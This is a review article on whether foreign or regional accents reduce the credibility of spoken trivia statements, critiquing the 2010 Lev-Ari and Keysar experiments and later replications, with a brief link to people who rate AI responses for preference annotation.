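# Accent, dialect and perceived credibility, from speech experiments to the people who rate AI responses

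## How an accent could change belief, and how belief is measured

Psychologists and linguists have long studied how people react to foreign and regional accents, including whether listeners judge a statement less likely to be true when someone reads it to them in a foreign accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, reported this effect in two small experiments and attributed it to the extra effort of understanding accented speech. Most later studies did not find it, although listeners often rate the speakers themselves lower. A related question now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build AI systems pay people around the world, who grew up with or learned different kinds of English, to judge written responses.

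### Accent, dialect and the effort of listening

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) defines it as each person's own manner of pronouncing words and sentences, so by that definition everybody has one. A dialect is a regional, national or social variety of a language that its speakers grow up with, and it has its own words and grammar as well as pronunciation. A Glaswegian and a Texan may therefore find each other hard to understand, although both are native speakers of English, meaning that they acquired it in early childhood. A non-native speaker came to the language later. Studies draw the line between native and non-native speakers in different places, and it is hard to draw at all for people who grew up with several languages.

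Researchers measure accented speech in several ways, because a listener can notice an accent without having trouble with it. Accent strength is how far the pronunciation seems to depart from the listener's own standard. Intelligibility is how much of the speech the listener gets right, for example when writing it down. Comprehensibility is how easy the listener says the speech was to understand. Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing compared all three measures in 1995, using recordings of second-language learners. In a later commentary on the study, *Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux*, they describe the measures as related but partly independent, and stress that a speaker can have a heavy accent and still be highly intelligible. *Foreign Accent, Comprehensibility, and Intelligibility in the Speech of Second Language*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists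 one repeat of the study, with learners of Spanish, and counts it as a success.

In another 1995 study, Munro and Derwing measured how long listeners took to process speech. Non-native speech tended to take longer than native speech, but they found no relation between processing time and the strength of the accent. A listener can thus write down every word correctly and still have worked harder to understand it, and a stronger accent does not necessarily take more effort. An experimenter testing whether effort lowers belief therefore has to show that an accent is hard to process, and choosing a strong one is not enough.

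### Why ease might feel like truth

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in a piece of speech or text. Crisp print, a clear recording and a common phrase all make it feel easier. According to Schwarz et al. (2021), a review of several decades of experiments, people are more sensitive to this feeling than to its source. A reader who struggles with a poor typeface may take the difficulty as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. This influence fades once the reader realises that the typeface caused the difficulty.

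In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement that is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white computer screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red letters were easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students judged the harder sentences true about as often as chance would produce, and the easier ones more often. The colour of the letters has no bearing on geography, so the difference seems to come from how easy the sentences were to read. It was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average).

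This result now looks less secure. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies, modelled on a 2008 follow-up, in which colour contrast made no difference to judgements of truth. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the lack of an effect can't be explained by the colours failing to make reading easier. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with the published studies, the effect of contrast appeared less robust than researchers had supposed.

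The evidence that repetition affects belief is stronger. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had people judge a set of statements, then judge a mixture of old and new ones two and four weeks later. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, the participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 of a standard deviation. That figure is corrected for the fact that small studies with weak results tend to be missing from the literature. The effect shrank to about 0.10 when people had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they encountered it. The usual explanation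 is that repeated statements are easier to process, and Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit Reber and Schwarz with the first test of that idea. Another theory holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. If that theory is right, the many studies of repetition give less support to claims about accents, because an accent doesn't affect those links.

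Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argued that people learn to associate ease of processing with truth. True statements are repeated more often than false ones, so statements that are easy to process are more often correct. To test this, Unkelbach trained people in the opposite association. Participants sorted obvious truths and falsehoods, with feedback after every answer, while the true statements always appeared in faint, hard-to-read colours and the false ones in strong colours. When they then judged statements whose truth they did not know, they leaned towards believing the faint ones. In a further experiment, the training also reversed the effect of repetition, so that new statements seemed truer than repeated ones.

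Researchers disagree about how deeply such training changes people's judgements. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link between ease and truth harder to reverse when they trained people with repeated statements than with colours. Schwarz et al. doubt that such learning lasts outside the laboratory. Still, if people learn the link from experience, its strength may vary between listeners. Someone whose doctor and best teachers all spoke with foreign accents may be less inclined to doubt a statement because the speech is hard to follow.

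### Fluency, stereotype and leniency

Lev-Ari and Keysar explain their result by applying this reasoning to speech. In their explanation, called the fluency account here, accented statements seem less true because they are harder to process, and listeners mistake that difficulty for a fault in the statement.

According to the stereotype account, an accent can reduce belief even when it is easy to understand. Listeners recognise almost at once that the speaker is an outsider, and this brings to mind their opinion of the speaker's group. If they think its members are less competent or less honest, they believe the speaker less. How much less should then depend on where the speaker seems to come from.

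Under the leniency account, listeners make allowances for non-native speakers and so accept more of what they say. There is some evidence of such allowances outside judgements of truth. *Chinese comprehenders' interpretation of underinformativeness in L1 and L2 accented speech narratives* cites earlier findings that people more readily forgive a foreign-accented speaker who leaves out information, and *Would you respect a norm if it sounds foreign?* cites work in which native listeners were less sensitive to foreign speakers' grammatical errors. For facts that listeners don't know, Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest a more specific reason for leniency. Listeners assume that a fellow native knows roughly what they do, but that a foreigner may well know other things and so deserves the benefit of the doubt.

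The accounts make different predictions once an experimenter changes something other than the presence of an accent.

| Situation | Fluency account | Stereotype account | Leniency account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rather than mild foreign accent | Larger loss of belief, if the heavy accent is harder to follow | Loss depends mainly on the group the accent suggests | No loss, possibly a gain |
| Background noise over a native speaker | Loss | No change | No change |
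| Practice in listening to the accent beforehand | Loss shrinks | Little change, since the speaker still sounds foreign | Little change |
| Unfamiliar native dialect | Loss only if it is hard to follow | Loss if listeners look down on its speakers | No change, since the speaker is native |
| Written text labelled as a foreigner's | No change, since the words are as easy to read | Loss | Gain |

The written label separates the three accounts most clearly, because the fluency account predicts no effect from it, while the other two predict opposite effects. Noise is a weaker test because listeners can easily hear that a recording is noisy, and under Schwarz and colleagues' own theory, people discount a difficulty when its cause is obvious to them. If noise did not change belief, a defender of the fluency account could reply that an accent is a less obvious source of difficulty.

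The accounts are also compatible. Lorenzoni and colleagues raise the possibility that leniency increases belief while effort reduces it, so that an experiment finds no difference. A null result in a simple comparison of native and foreign voices is therefore evidence against a large net loss of belief, but weaker evidence that effort plays no part. Only the more specific tests in the table can settle whether effort matters.

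### The trivia task and what it measures

In most experiments on accent and belief, listeners hear recordings of short factual statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and give each a truth rating, a mark showing how true it seems. Lev-Ari and Keysar had listeners mark a 14 cm line running from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then measured the distance of each mark from the false end. Lorenzoni and colleagues used a six-point scale, which has no middle option for people who do not know. Different listeners hear the same statement in different accents, so a difference between accents cannot come from some statements being more plausible than others.

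Researchers deliberately choose statements that few people know to be true or false, often after testing them on a separate group. Someone who knows the answer can rely on memory, which leaves the accent little influence. Lev-Ari and Keysar's participants claimed to know the answer for only 6.1% of the statements. The ratings therefore describe very weak beliefs. In Lorenzoni and colleagues' study, new statements in a native accent averaged 3.58 on the scale from 1 to 6, almost exactly the midpoint. A shift from such a value means that people's guesses have changed slightly. It is much weaker evidence of how an accent affects belief in a witness or a doctor, whose listeners have other information and more reason to think.

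Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to keep stereotypes out of the ratings by telling listeners that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written. Each listener also recorded a few statements first, to see what the speaker's job was like. The speaker's honesty or expertise should then be irrelevant. However, the instruction can only address inferences that listeners make deliberately. If hearing an accent calls up a stereotype automatically, as Lorenzoni and colleagues suppose, the stereotype may still have some effect on the rating.

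They tried to reduce that risk differently. One group of listeners heard only native speakers and another heard only foreign ones, because people who hear both are more likely to sort them into "us" and "them". This separation may also weaken any effect of fluency. Schwarz et al. note that ease of processing has more influence when it changes from one item to the next than when everything a person hears is equally hard. A mixed design is therefore more likely than a separated one to show a loss of credibility, whether the cause is sorting or fluency.

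Belief also has to be measured separately from opinions of the speaker, because a low rating of the speaker doesn't show that listeners doubt the statement. Schwarz et al. list five things people consider when they assess a claim: whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether the source is credible, whether others agree, and whether there is evidence for it. Only source credibility concerns the speaker, and it hardly applies to a speaker who is reading someone else's script. In Lorenzoni and colleagues' study, a separate panel rated the foreign voices lower than the native ones on eight of eleven traits, including honesty, competence and trustworthiness, yet listeners in the main experiment gave foreign-accented and native-accented statements similar truth ratings. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, and the main experiment had only 60 participants,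 so the study could have missed a small link.

### From hearing to reading

Preference annotation is the paid work of comparing or grading AI responses. Typically, an annotator sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores new responses. The scores are meant to predict what annotators would prefer. The company then adjusts its main model to produce responses that score well, so the annotators' preferences influence far more text than they read.

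A written response has no accent, so readers don't have to decode unfamiliar vowels, but its wording, spelling and grammar could still affect belief. Schwarz et al. note that a person's native language partly determines which word combinations feel familiar, and they describe experiments in which people more readily believed new claims made up of common phrases. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between written and spoken statements in the illusory truth effect (0.38 against 0.30 of a standard deviation), so at least one effect that researchers attribute to fluency occurs in both media. But that evidence concerns repetition, and the trouble with colour contrast suggests that making text easier to read does not always make it more believable.

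Annotation also differs from the accent experiments in that the same text goes to varied readers, whereas the experiments vary the speakers and use listeners who share a native language. Annotators also choose between whole responses, judging usefulness and tone as well as truth. Schwarz et al. report that people generally rely less on the feeling of ease, and more on content, when they care about being accurate and have time to think. This applies to annotators who can stop to look up a fact, but may not apply to those hurrying through a long queue.

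## The 2010 experiments that reported a loss of credibility

To test whether listening effort alone can lower belief, Lev-Ari and Keysar had nine people record the same 45 trivia statements in English. Three were native speakers, three had what the researchers call a mild accent, and three had a heavy one.

Four native English speakers sorted the foreign voices into "mild" and "heavy" by listening to sample sentences and marking each speaker on a line from "extremely easy" to "extremely difficult" to understand. The labels therefore describe how easy the speakers were to understand rather than how strong their accents were. The judges agreed 97% of the time on how to divide five of the speakers. They could not agree about the sixth, so the researchers found a replacement whom two judges always rated harder to understand than the mild group. The mild speakers' native languages were Polish,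 Turkish and Austrian German, and the heavy speakers' were Korean, Turkish and Italian.

### The first experiment

Thirty native speakers of American English took part in what they thought was a study of intuition. The researchers excluded two who guessed its real purpose. To make the messenger instruction vivid, the researchers had each participant record five statements, supposedly for later participants, and told them afterwards which were true. The experimenter explained that the voices they were about to hear belonged to past participants who had done the same.

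Each participant then rated 15 statements from each accent group, five per speaker, in mixed order. Two further native speakers read extra statements to make the accents less conspicuous. On the 14 cm line, the native speakers' statements averaged 7.59 cm from the false end, those in a mild accent 6.95 cm and those in a heavy accent 6.84 cm. The accented statements thus scored 0.64 and 0.75 cm lower, or about 4.6% and 5.4% of the line. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning they were larger than chance variation among listeners and statements would readily produce.

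Judging the size of such a gap requires knowing how much individual ratings vary, and the 2010 paper gives no usable figure for that. *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility* (2024), a German study that reused most of the statements and the same kind of rating line, found standard deviations of 3.3 to 3.8 cm. If American listeners varied about as much, the 2010 losses were roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

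The midpoint of the line is 7 cm, so on average listeners did not disbelieve the accented statements. They leaned slightly towards believing the native speakers and hardly leaned either way for the accented speakers. Listeners could have produced this pattern by marking the middle when they missed a word. Participants could report that they had not understood a statement, but Lev-Ari and Keysar do not say how many such reports there were or how they treated them. Some of the loss of credibility might therefore come from listeners failing to catch the claim rather than from the effort of following a claim they heard correctly.

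Lev-Ari and Keysar also concluded that accent affects listeners' judgments even when they know the answer, because they detected no difference in the accent effect between known and unknown statements. But participants claimed to know only 6.1% of the answers, or about 77 of 1,260 ratings spread over three accent groups, which is far too few to support the conclusion.

The result for heavy accents fits the fluency account poorly. The researchers had chosen those speakers because they were harder to understand, so their statements should have lost more credibility than those of speakers with mild accents. The extra loss was only 0.11 cm and could easily be chance. Lev-Ari and Keysar had foreseen that a heavy accent might alert listeners to the source of their difficulty, and they suggest that listeners may have tried to correct for it but not corrected enough. This is possible, but if the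 account includes such corrections, it is compatible with a heavy accent reducing credibility more than a mild one, by the same amount, or less. A simpler explanation, under the stereotype account, is that all six speakers sounded foreign and listeners reacted to that.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference between mild and heavy accents. The reported statistics imply a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of roughly a quarter of a centimetre for each loss. Heavy accents could therefore have lowered credibility ratings by half a centimetre more than mild ones without an experiment with 28 listeners detecting it. The main finding is also imprecise. An estimated loss much below half a centimetre would not have been statistically significant, so if the true loss is smaller than that, an experiment of this size could find a significant loss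 only by overestimating it.

### Telling listeners about the difficulty

In the second experiment, another 27 native speakers heard the same recordings. This time the experimenter told them that the study was about how the difficulty of understanding speech affects whether people believe it. They heard each speaker's five statements in a row, then rated how difficult that speaker was to understand.

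| Speakers | Experiment 1 (28 listeners) | Gap from native | Experiment 2 (27 listeners) | Gap from native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 7.59 cm | – | 7.47 cm | – |
| Mild accent | 6.95 cm | −0.64 cm (4.6% of the line) | 7.52 cm | +0.05 cm (0.4%) |
| Heavy accent | 6.84 cm | −0.75 cm (5.4%) | 6.90 cm | −0.57 cm (4.1%) |

Lev-Ari and Keysar reasoned that if effort caused the loss of credibility, a warning should reduce it, just as readers discount the effect of a poor typeface once they notice it. After a warning, the loss disappeared for mild accents but remained for heavy ones. They infer that listeners corrected for mild accents, and tried to correct for heavy ones but could not do so fully. They also found that listeners gave lower truth ratings to speakers whom they rated harder to understand.

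The second experiment changed the procedure as well as adding the warning, and Lev-Ari and Keysar acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison with the first. The first experiment mixed the accents, whereas in the second the listeners heard five statements from one person before moving on. That gave them a little practice with each voice and made difficulty vary less from one statement to the next, which by Schwarz and colleagues' reasoning should weaken its influence. The loss of credibility for mild accents might therefore have shrunk without any deliberate correction. A group that heard the speakers one at a time, without the warning, would have separated these possibilities. A footnote mentions an additional group who received different instructions, but Lev-Ari and Keysar considered those instructions irrelevant to their report and published no results for it.

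A warning could also reduce an effect of prejudice. Participants who are told that a study is about speech that is hard to understand, and then hear foreign accents, may suspect that the researchers are looking for bias against foreigners and try to appear fair. This explains well enough why they made allowance for mild accents, but it is less clear why they made none for heavy ones. The fluency account explains this difference better. But the participants also knew the hypothesis, so some may have given lower ratings to speakers they struggled to understand because they thought that was the expected result.

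The difficulty ratings give less support than they seem to for the idea that listeners doubt speakers because they are hard to understand. Lev-Ari and Keysar replaced the accent groups with these ratings in their analysis instead of including both. They had chosen the three speakers with heavy accents for being hard to understand, so difficulty would go with lower belief even if listeners doubted those speakers for some other reason. A better test would check whether, within the heavy-accent group, each listener gave lower truth ratings to the speakers they found harder to understand, but the paper does not report one. Listeners also rated each speaker's difficulty after judging the statements, so doubts about the statements could have influenced the difficulty ratings.

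### What the messenger instruction leaves open

Given the messenger instruction, the loss of credibility is unlikely to have come from considered judgements about what the speakers knew. But the instruction could not prevent an automatic reaction to outsiders, and Lev-Ari and Keysar themselves write that native speakers quickly take a foreign accent as a sign that someone is an outsider. Every participant also heard both native and foreign voices, a mixture that Lorenzoni and colleagues later avoided.

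Lev-Ari and Keysar give two further arguments against prejudice as the explanation. First, the two experiments produced different patterns, which they would not expect if listeners were reacting to foreigners. But this argument relies on comparing the experiments, which they advise against. Second, participants could not identify the speakers' native languages when asked afterwards. This makes it less likely that stereotypes about particular groups, such as Koreans or Italians, mattered. It doesn't rule out a general wariness of people who sound foreign, since listeners can feel that without knowing where a speaker comes from.

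An experimenter can separate effort from such wariness only by making the same foreign speakers easier to follow. A 2021 study tried to do this by giving listeners practice with an accent. Its result is also in doubt, because a close replication, *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024), found no effect of accent or practice.

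### Three voices for each accent

Speakers differ in more than accent. Some sound confident, some read aloud badly, and some have voices that people like. With only three speakers in a group, these differences may not cancel out.

Suppose that accent has no effect, and that listeners give every speaker an average of 7.59 cm except one mildly accented man, who sounds unsure of himself and averages 5.67 cm. The mean for his group is then (7.59 + 7.59 + 5.67) / 3 = 6.95 cm, the same as in the first experiment. Nearly 2 cm is a lot for one voice to lose, but smaller differences are enough if they occur in both groups. A native speaker who gains 0.96 cm by sounding authoritative and a foreign speaker who loses 0.96 cm by sounding hesitant would produce the same 0.64 cm gap between their groups.

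An unusually convincing native speaker would also make both groups of foreign speakers seem less credible by comparison. This could help explain why heavy accents reduced credibility no more than mild ones in the first experiment. The paper gives averages for the groups but not for the nine speakers, so readers can't tell whether anything like this happened.

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe how this problem misled research on whether jurors believe child witnesses. Studies had contradicted one another, and most had used a single child and a single adult reading from a script. Wells and two colleagues then recorded 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups, so the earlier researchers had in effect been comparing one particular child with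 one particular adult.

Using two or three speakers per group helps only a little. Wells and Windschitl calculate that if two groups don't really differ and a researcher picks two people from each, there is a one-in-three chance that both people from one group will score higher than both from the other. With three from each, the chance is still one in ten, and the averages can differ noticeably even when the groups overlap. Adding listeners doesn't fix this, because it only measures the same voices more precisely.

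Lev-Ari and Keysar dealt with the equivalent problem for statements. Every speaker recorded all 45, and the researchers varied who read which statement to whom. Their statistical model also allowed for some listeners being more trusting and some statements more plausible than others, but it didn't allow for differences between speakers. The significant results are therefore evidence that other listeners would respond similarly to these nine people, but much weaker evidence about non-native speakers in general. The second experiment used the same recordings, so it has the same limitation. Such omissions were common at the time. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticizes researchers for seldom taking the choice of stimuli into account despite many warnings.

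The model may have been too simple even for listeners and statements. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) showed with simulations that an analysis can produce far too many false positives if it allows only for differences in people's average ratings. People may also differ in how strongly they react to an accent, and Lev-Ari and Keysar don't mention allowing for that.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen stimuli, such as the speakers in an accent study, are often enough if researchers show the result for each one. He reanalysed a study in which a powerful pose seemed to make no difference to how often participants chose Black partners, who were picked 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. For about half of the people photographed, the pose made a significant difference, in one direction or the other. If the 2010 paper had shown all six foreign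 speakers scoring below all three native ones, the case for an effect of accent would be much stronger.

In the German study from 2024, ratings differed even between groups of native speakers. Listeners gave four native-speaking children an average of 6.7 cm and four native-speaking adults 6.3. The researchers attribute this to leniency towards children, though with only four voices in each group, individual differences could have contributed. Using few voices can also hide a real effect. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, found no loss of belief in foreign-accented statements among 65 listeners, but a single native speaker read all the statements used for comparison.

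### How the finding was reported

Journalists reported on the study within weeks. HealthDay's *Does a Foreign Accent Hurt Credibility?* (2010) said that "the heavier the accent, the lower the score", although the two foreign groups' scores in the first experiment differed by about a millimetre. Jarrett (2010), in *Speakers with a foreign accent are perceived as less credible*, gave the British Psychological Society's readers the sample sizes and averages, but also stated as fact that prejudice was not the only cause.

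Several reports quickly applied the findings about trivia statements to working life. Scientific American's *Why the Brain Doubts a Foreign Accent* warned of consequences for job seekers, court witnesses and college instructors, and Fierce Healthcare's *Do accents make foreign-born healthcare workers seem less credible?* warned of consequences for medical staff born abroad. Lev-Ari and Keysar had encouraged this by suggesting in their paper that an accent might harm job seekers, eyewitnesses and news anchors. Their participants had rated only the truth of statements that somebody else had written, not the credibility of the speakers, and had not judged anyone in these roles.

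Some academic papers blur the same distinction. *Accent Bias in Professional Evaluations* (2024) cites the experiments among its evidence that people often perceive second-language speakers as less intelligent, trustworthy, credible and competent. Researchers who have tested the effect on truth ratings are more cautious. Lorenzoni and colleagues call the study "pioneering" but did not find the effect themselves. Barlow and colleagues describe the later results as mixed and the effects as relatively small.

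## Attempts to repeat the result in other languages and countries

Since 2010, researchers in several countries have asked native listeners to rate trivia statements read in native and foreign accents. With one very small exception, the experiments described here did not find the loss of credibility that Lev-Ari and Keysar reported. None of them is a close replication, because they all used new speakers and most also changed the language, the rating scale or the groups compared. Any of those changes could explain a different result.

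### Noise over a native voice

Souza and Markman, working with students at the University of Texas at Austin, set out to extend the 2010 finding. They reasoned that if the effort of understanding an accent lowers belief, background noise over a native speaker's voice should lower it too. In their first experiment, 26 students rated the truth of 48 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. One native speaker read all the statements, against white noise (a steady hiss) that was 17, 12 or 6 decibels quieter than the voice. A separate group found the statements with the loudest noise harder to understand than the rest, but the truth ratings did not differ reliably between noise levels.

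Because few people have to follow speech through a hiss, Souza and Markman tried again with babble, the sound of several people talking at once. Their first babble experiment was uninformative because listeners found its three noise levels about equally difficult. They then raised the babble until it was as loud as the voice or slightly louder, which made some levels clearly harder than others. Thirteen new listeners still believed the statements equally at every level.

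These groups were small. Souza and Markman left out recordings without noise to avoid making listeners suspicious, so they could compare only noisier speech with less noisy speech. They would have missed any loss of belief that was the same at every noise level. Listeners may also discount difficulty that obviously comes from noise. The experiments are therefore evidence against the simple idea that any extra effort lowers belief, but weaker evidence about accents.

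### Foreign voices in Texas and Switzerland

Souza and Markman's second study was closer to the original. Sixty-five students each rated the truth of 48 statements from 1 to 10. Two Brazilian women had read a third of the statements, two Korean women another third, and one native speaker of English the rest. A separate group confirmed that the foreign voices sounded much more accented than the native one. The average truth ratings for the three accents were almost identical. The F statistic, which compares the differences between the averages with those expected from chance alone, was 0.18. A value near 1 is typical when there is no effect.

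Souza and Markman do not describe a messenger instruction, so their listeners may have had more reason than those in 2010 to consider what the speaker knew. If these listeners thought foreigners less knowledgeable, a loss of credibility should have been more likely. But Souza and Markman had checked only whether the voices sounded foreign, not whether they were hard to understand.

A third study checked how difficult the voices were to follow. The foreign voices scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.05 for the native ones. Sixty students read the specifications of six products, heard a customer's review of each and estimated its price. If listeners gave less weight to reviews that were hard to follow, a foreign accent should have narrowed the gap between estimates after good and bad reviews. The reviews had a large effect, with estimates averaging 0.44 after good ones and 0.17 after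 bad ones on a standardised scale from 0 to 1. The accent had no reliable effect on estimates overall or on that gap. But each student heard only three reviews in a foreign accent, and estimating a product's price is different from judging whether a claim is true.

Lorenzoni and colleagues also cite a Swiss survey, published in 2017, that found no effect of accent. It was much larger than the other experiments, with 194 French-speaking and 183 Swiss-German-speaking participants, who each rated 48 statements online. The speakers had French, Swiss-German, Italian or English accents, so each group heard its own accent and three foreign ones. Swiss listeners were likely to recognise these accents, whereas listeners in the 2010 experiment could not identify the speakers' native languages.

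That gave national stereotypes a good chance to affect the ratings. Before submitting their answers, participants also matched a list of adjectives, including "credible" and "honest", with the language groups. They considered some groups more credible than others but did not rate statements in those groups' accents as truer. This fits the stereotype account only if people set aside their opinions of a group when judging trivia in which the speaker has no stake.

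### Forty Italian recordings

Most of this research is weakened by using too few voices. Lorenzoni and colleagues addressed this by recording 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 strongly accented foreign speakers from 16 countries. They hoped the variety would keep listeners from getting used to any one accent.

About half of their 60 participants heard only foreign voices, and the rest heard only native ones. They first listened to 40 statements and judged whether each was interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they rated the truth of 80 statements, the same 40 and 40 new ones, on the scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.58 in a native accent and 3.50 in a foreign one. The difference was not significant, though hearing only one kind of accent may have weakened any effect of fluency. Repeated statements averaged 4.17 and 4.15, a similar gain in both groups (0.59 and 0.65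 points).

Lorenzoni and colleagues expected a foreign accent to reduce the gain from repetition, because earlier research found that repetition has a larger effect on statements that are easy to understand. The opposite prediction is also plausible, since a listener who struggled with a statement the first time has more to gain from hearing it again. Equal gains are therefore weak evidence for or against the fluency account. They do show that the participants were paying attention and that something other than content could move their ratings by 12% or 13% of the scale, whereas Souza and Markman could not rule out that their listeners had been too bored by the trivia to react to anything.

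### When the accents come with other differences

In the Czech Republic, Podlipský, Šimáčková and Petráž played native and foreign-accented English to native and non-native listeners for *Is there an interlanguage speech credibility benefit?* (2016). The native listeners showed no general distrust of the accented statements, but the accented statements that were harder to understand also tended to seem less true. Podlipský and colleagues call the correlation moderate and regard it as limited support for the fluency account. *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility*, the German study from 2024, describes the same result as a mild correlation with response times.

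The German researchers also point out a flaw in the Czech design. Different speakers read different statements, so a difference in belief could come from the statements themselves. This affects the correlation too, because a complicated or surprising claim may take longer to follow and seem less likely, whichever speaker reads it.

*Interlanguage Speech Credibility Benefit*, a Czech thesis that appears to describe an earlier stage of this research, contains the one exception to the null results. Four Americans and four Czechs recorded English statements, with each group providing half of the final set, and the researcher added noise as loud as the speech. Native listeners, who received a messenger instruction, rated the statements on an 18-point scale and believed the Americans more. But there were only six native listeners, all Americans who had lived in the Czech Republic for about four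 years on average.

The thesis also used three other American listeners to measure how hard each recording was to understand. The Czech-accented recordings were harder overall, as the fluency account predicts. Within each accent, however, the six Americans did not believe the harder recordings less. The thesis therefore attributes the loss of credibility to unconscious prejudice, despite the messenger instruction. With so few listeners, the loss and the lack of a correlation are both weak evidence, and the larger published study did not confirm the loss.

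In one experiment in the German study, 49 listeners heard four non-native women, whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and four native children aged 6 to 11. The women and the children both received an average rating of 5.9 cm. The finding mentioned earlier, that native children were rated higher than native adults, came from a second experiment, in which 27 other listeners heard the same recordings of the children.

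No listener heard both native and non-native adults, so the study cannot show directly whether a foreign accent made any difference. Comparing the averages across the two experiments gives contradictory results. The native adults averaged 6.3 cm, 0.4 cm more than the non-native adults at 5.9 cm. However, the same recordings of children averaged 6.7 cm in the second experiment, which used native adults, and 5.9 cm in the first, which used non-native adults. Listeners in the second experiment evidently gave higher ratings in general, perhaps because they came to a laboratory while the others took part online. Relative to the children, the non-native adults scored about a third of a centimetre higher than the native adults.

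The German researchers take this as a sign of leniency towards foreign speakers as well as children. Their reasoning depends on children sounding equally convincing next to foreign and native adults. If a child's credibility differs between the two comparisons, the foreign speakers' apparent advantage could disappear.

### Brain recordings and ratings from the same listeners

Foucart, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Foreignness or Processing Fluency?*, also recorded listeners' brain activity, which can reveal reactions that don't show up in their deliberate ratings. They published the study as a registered report, which means the journal accepted their plan before they had results. This protects against two common sources of false findings: researchers choosing their analysis after seeing the data, and journals rejecting papers that find no effect.

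The researchers examined the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits poorly with what the listener knows or expects. If a foreign accent made information less acceptable from the start, the N400 should have differed between native and foreign speakers. Neither the N400 nor the truth ratings differed significantly. An earlier response to the sound of the speech, the P200, was larger for native speakers, so the brain recordings could detect some difference between the voices. But the P200 analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had not predicted its result.

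CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes another of the group's experiments, in which native speakers of Dutch heard sentences that were true and familiar, true but unfamiliar, or plainly false. As expected, the N400 was larger for the false and unfamiliar sentences than for the familiar ones. The accent did not change the N400 or whether listeners judged the sentences true.

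In both experiments, listeners rated the foreign speakers lower in status. Unlike in Lorenzoni and colleagues' study, the same people judged the speakers and the statements, so the registered report is better evidence that someone can look down on a speaker and still believe what the speaker reads out.

### Whether the experiments could have detected a 5% loss

A null result is informative only if the experiment was precise enough to detect a loss in credibility of the expected size. The losses in the first 2010 experiment were close to 5% of the scale, so 5% is a reasonable benchmark. That is 0.7 cm on the 14 cm line, 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 6. An experiment excludes such a loss if 5% lies outside its 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

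| Experiment | Native listeners | Voices | Foreign compared with native, as a share of the scale | Excludes a 5% loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, first experiment | 28 | 6 foreign, 3 native | 4.6% lower (mild accent), 5.4% lower (heavy) | – |
| Souza and Markman, second study | 65 | 4 foreign, 1 native | Less than 1% either way | Yes, but only for these five voices |
| Swiss survey, French speakers | 194 | Three foreign accents | No significant difference | Probably |
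| Swiss survey, Swiss-German speakers | 183 | Three foreign accents | No significant difference | Probably |
| Podlipský and colleagues | – | Czech and native speakers of English | No general loss | Not shown |
| Foucart and colleagues | – | Foreign and native | No significant difference | Not shown |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues, new statements | 60 | 20 foreign, 20 native | 1.6% lower | No, though only narrowly |
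| Lorenzoni and colleagues, repeated statements | 60 | 20 foreign, 20 native | 0.4% lower | – |
| *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility* | 49 and 27 | 4 foreign adults, 4 native adults, 4 children | 2.4% higher, measured against the children | Only if the children are a fair standard |

A rough calculation for the Texan study puts the largest plausible loss from an accent at about 0.33 points, or just under 4% of the scale. Each accent received 65 × 16 = 1,040 ratings. If ratings varied as much as in the white-noise experiment, where the standard deviation was 2.85 points, the difference between two accents has a standard error of 2.85 × √(2/1,040), or about 0.13 points. An F of 0.18 then means that no two averages were more than about 0.08 points apart, and adding two standard errors gives the 0.33 points. The study would still exclude a 5% loss if the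 true standard error were a third larger.

This calculation treats the five voices as fixed, and only one of them belonged to a native speaker. If voices differ in how convincing they sound, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, comparing one native voice with four foreign ones adds a standard error of 0.3 × √(1 + 1/4), or about 0.34 points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±0.7 points. An unconvincing native speaker could easily have hidden a 5% loss. If voices varied as much relative to the scale in the Italian experiment, its 20 voices on each side would add a margin of only about 2% of the scale.

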